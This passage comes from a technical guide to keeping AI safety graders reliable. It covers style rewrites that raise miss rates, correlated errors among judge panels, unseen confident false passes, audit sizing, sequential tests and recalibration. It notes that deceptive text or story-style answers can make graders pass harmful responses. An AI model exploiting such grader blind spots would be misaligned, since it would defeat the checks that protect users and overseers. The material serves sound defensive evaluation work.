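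*A Coin Flip for Safety* instead proposes keeping only the 41 requests on which graders were most accurate. This raises average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The smaller set may be useful for comparing attacks, but it is risky for release decisions because the developer would stop testing for the harms its grader is worst at recognising.

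### Changes in writing style

A grader can get worse without any new attack. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them unsafe, in different styles. Human labels stayed the same for at least 99% of the rewritten responses. The table gives the share of unsafe responses that each grader passed as safe.

| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
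|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest rise in the miss rate, 24 percentage points, amounts to only 12 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a new version of the developer's model that tends to answer in stories could raise the rate in the same way. Eiras and colleagues also found that text designed to deceive graders could make some of them pass every harmful response.

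### When several graders agree

Graders can agree and all be wrong, as in the earlier cancer drug example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several requests on which its graders were nearly unanimous but usually wrong. It also collected 971 responses that at most one of the four graders judged correctly.

Graders make many of the same mistakes, so a panel contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. If k graders have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

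k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

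*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests newer models, including on safety data. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. Although the three models came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. A panel of 11 frontier and smaller open-weight models was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges.

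A new attack could fool most of a panel at once, and the graders would still agree with each other. The developer should therefore measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong on labelled responses, and audit those verdicts like any other confident verdict.

### Errors that never reach the review queue

People read the items on which the grader abstains, so they find the errors that it was unsure about. They never see a false pass that the grader issued with 99.9% confidence. Suppose the developer tests a new model and gets these results:

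| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 861 | 929 |
| Fails | 39 | 31 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 40 |
| Unsafe responses among the passes | 4 | 20 |

The developer can see only the first three rows. The new model seems safer, the grader seems more certain, and nothing strange turns up in the 40 reviews. The pipeline saves 60 reviews, worth 120, but makes 16 more false passes, a loss of 1,600.

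A falling abstention rate may be a good sign if responses have become easier to judge, but it can also mean that the grader is overconfident on unfamiliar material, that its provider has changed it, or that the code is broken. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes reasoning models that reach their output limit before giving a score, leaving an empty answer that the software reads as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. If the default counts as a confident pass, the system records no abstentions even though it is no longer grading the responses.

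Auditing only the verdicts that the grader issues isn't enough either. Kotte proves that a method that gets labels only for issued verdicts can't guarantee its error limit under arbitrary change, unless it never issues a verdict. For example, once the grader abstains on a whole slice, audits of issued verdicts can't show whether it has become reliable there again. The developer needs labels both for cases where the grader issued a verdict and for cases where it abstained.

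### How many passes to audit

A random audit of confident passes is the most direct check. Suppose 1% of them have been unsafe in the past, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 3%. It audits a fixed number of passes and raises an alarm if too many are unsafe. In the table, the alarm level keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

| Passes audited | Unsafe passes needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 3% |
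|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 262 | 6 | 5% | 80% |
| 390 | 8 | 4% | 90% |

An audit of 50 passes would usually miss a rise in the share of false passes from 1% to 3%. An audit of 390 costs 780 at the developer's prices, but with 861 passes, the rise adds about 17 false ones, which cost 1,700 in every evaluation.

The developer needs far fewer labels to find a problem concentrated in one slice. If a tenth of the passes came from a new attack and 21% of those were unsafe, while the rest stayed at 1%, the overall rate would also reach 3%. Auditing 20 passes from the attack slice, with an alarm at two unsafe ones, would catch the problem 94% of the time. Running the same check on ten slices takes 200 labels and has about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm.

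If the developer repeats the audit weekly, the chance of at least one false alarm grows from 5% for one audit to 64% over 20 weeks. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that re-running an ordinary significance test after every new observation gave false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead uses tests that stay valid however often somebody checks the results. A simple version for the developer starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 3 for each unsafe pass (0.03/0.01) and by about 0.98 for each safe one (0.97/0.99), and raises an alarm at 20. If the rate of unsafe passes is still 1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after an average of 230 to 310 audited passes. A long run of safe passes pushes the score far below 1 and delays the alarm, so the developer should reset the score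 to 1 whenever the attack or tested model changes.

Netflix runs an audit of this kind. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts about why a viewer might like a title. Every week, people rate about 300 of these texts, some accepted by the judge and some rejected, with extra weight on new titles. If 100 of the 300 were first-time passes, one week's sample would detect a rise from 1% to 3% about a third of the time.

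Netflix raises an alert when the judge's rate of agreement with the raters' majority falls more than two standard deviations below a typical rater's. The margin widens when raters disagree more. This is fair to the judge on difficult items, but it could be dangerous in a safety evaluation, where a new attack might confuse both the raters and the grader, so the developer should also keep a fixed error limit. No alert occurred during Netflix's five-week test, so its procedure for correcting a judge has not been tried in live use.

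### Alarms that need no labels

Audits are slow, so automatic signals can help show where to look. One signal is the share of responses that receive each verdict. Saeed and colleagues compared the frequencies of recent verdicts with earlier ones and detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each class was, which detectors based on confidence or text similarity had missed. But this signal can miss a grader that passes new unsafe responses, because the grader may fail about as many items as before. In the developer's example, fails only dropped from 39 to 31.

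In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) deal with this by monitoring passes and fails separately. They train small models on a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and raise an alarm when low estimates become more common. They tested this by gradually adding responses from ten harm categories that the small models hadn't seen in training. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the responses. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 unchanged streams.

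A further experiment added several categories one after another, and two later additions never triggered an alarm. Audits happened only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether those two additions were harmless. Random audits should therefore continue even when automatic monitors are in place.

Monitoring the grader's scores has another weakness, which is that a change in scores doesn't necessarily mean a change in accuracy. Leong detected 87% of constructed score changes with such a monitor. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic when the monitor hadn't been set up on similar traffic.

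The developer can also flag items that look unlike the labelled set. Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input was from known examples and applied a stricter threshold to the most distant ones. This changed the results very little, because unfamiliar items are sometimes easy and the grader sometimes misjudges familiar-looking ones. Distance is probably more useful for choosing extra items to audit than for deciding verdicts. Error predictors can also work to some extent on new material. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), predictors given labelled examples in their prompts were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate on unseen datasets than always trusting the grader, depending on the grader.

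### When to recalibrate

The developer should decide before the evaluation what each change or alarm will trigger.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A new version of the tested model | Audits a random sample of passes before it reports a result |
| A new attack method, language or harm category | Abstains on that slice until people have labelled enough of it to set a threshold |
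| A new policy | Relabels the affected items and checks that the grader's verdicts change |
| A new grader version, prompt or output limit | Regrades a fixed set of human-labelled responses and compares the scores |
| An alarm from an audit | Stops issuing verdicts in the affected slices and rechecks those issued since the last clean audit |
| An alarm from an automatic monitor | Audits the affected slices at once |

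The fixed set in the fourth row comes from Li, who calls its items anchors. Since the responses and their human labels never change, a shift in the scores must come from the grader. This method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 runs. It can't detect a new attack, because the anchors contain none of the new responses.

After an alarm, the developer needs fresh labels to refit the grader's confidence score or thresholds, and a separate set to test the result. Sandoval and Topcu used up to 300 labels for each attempt and another 300 for the test, all from a language model instead of human labellers. They accepted an update if the share of unsafe items caught fell by no more than five percentage points from its earlier level and the share of safe items blocked rose by no more than five. With at most four attempts, they reached an acceptable update in 79 of 100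 cases, and the process took a median of 600 labels.

A test on 300 labels can still approve a bad update by luck, because the measured share of unsafe items caught had a standard error of three to seven points. More labels for refitting helped in only eight further cases, and 13 never passed even with every label available, up to 3,720. The developer should therefore set a labelling budget in advance. If no update passes within that budget, the developer should abstain on the slice until it has a better grader.
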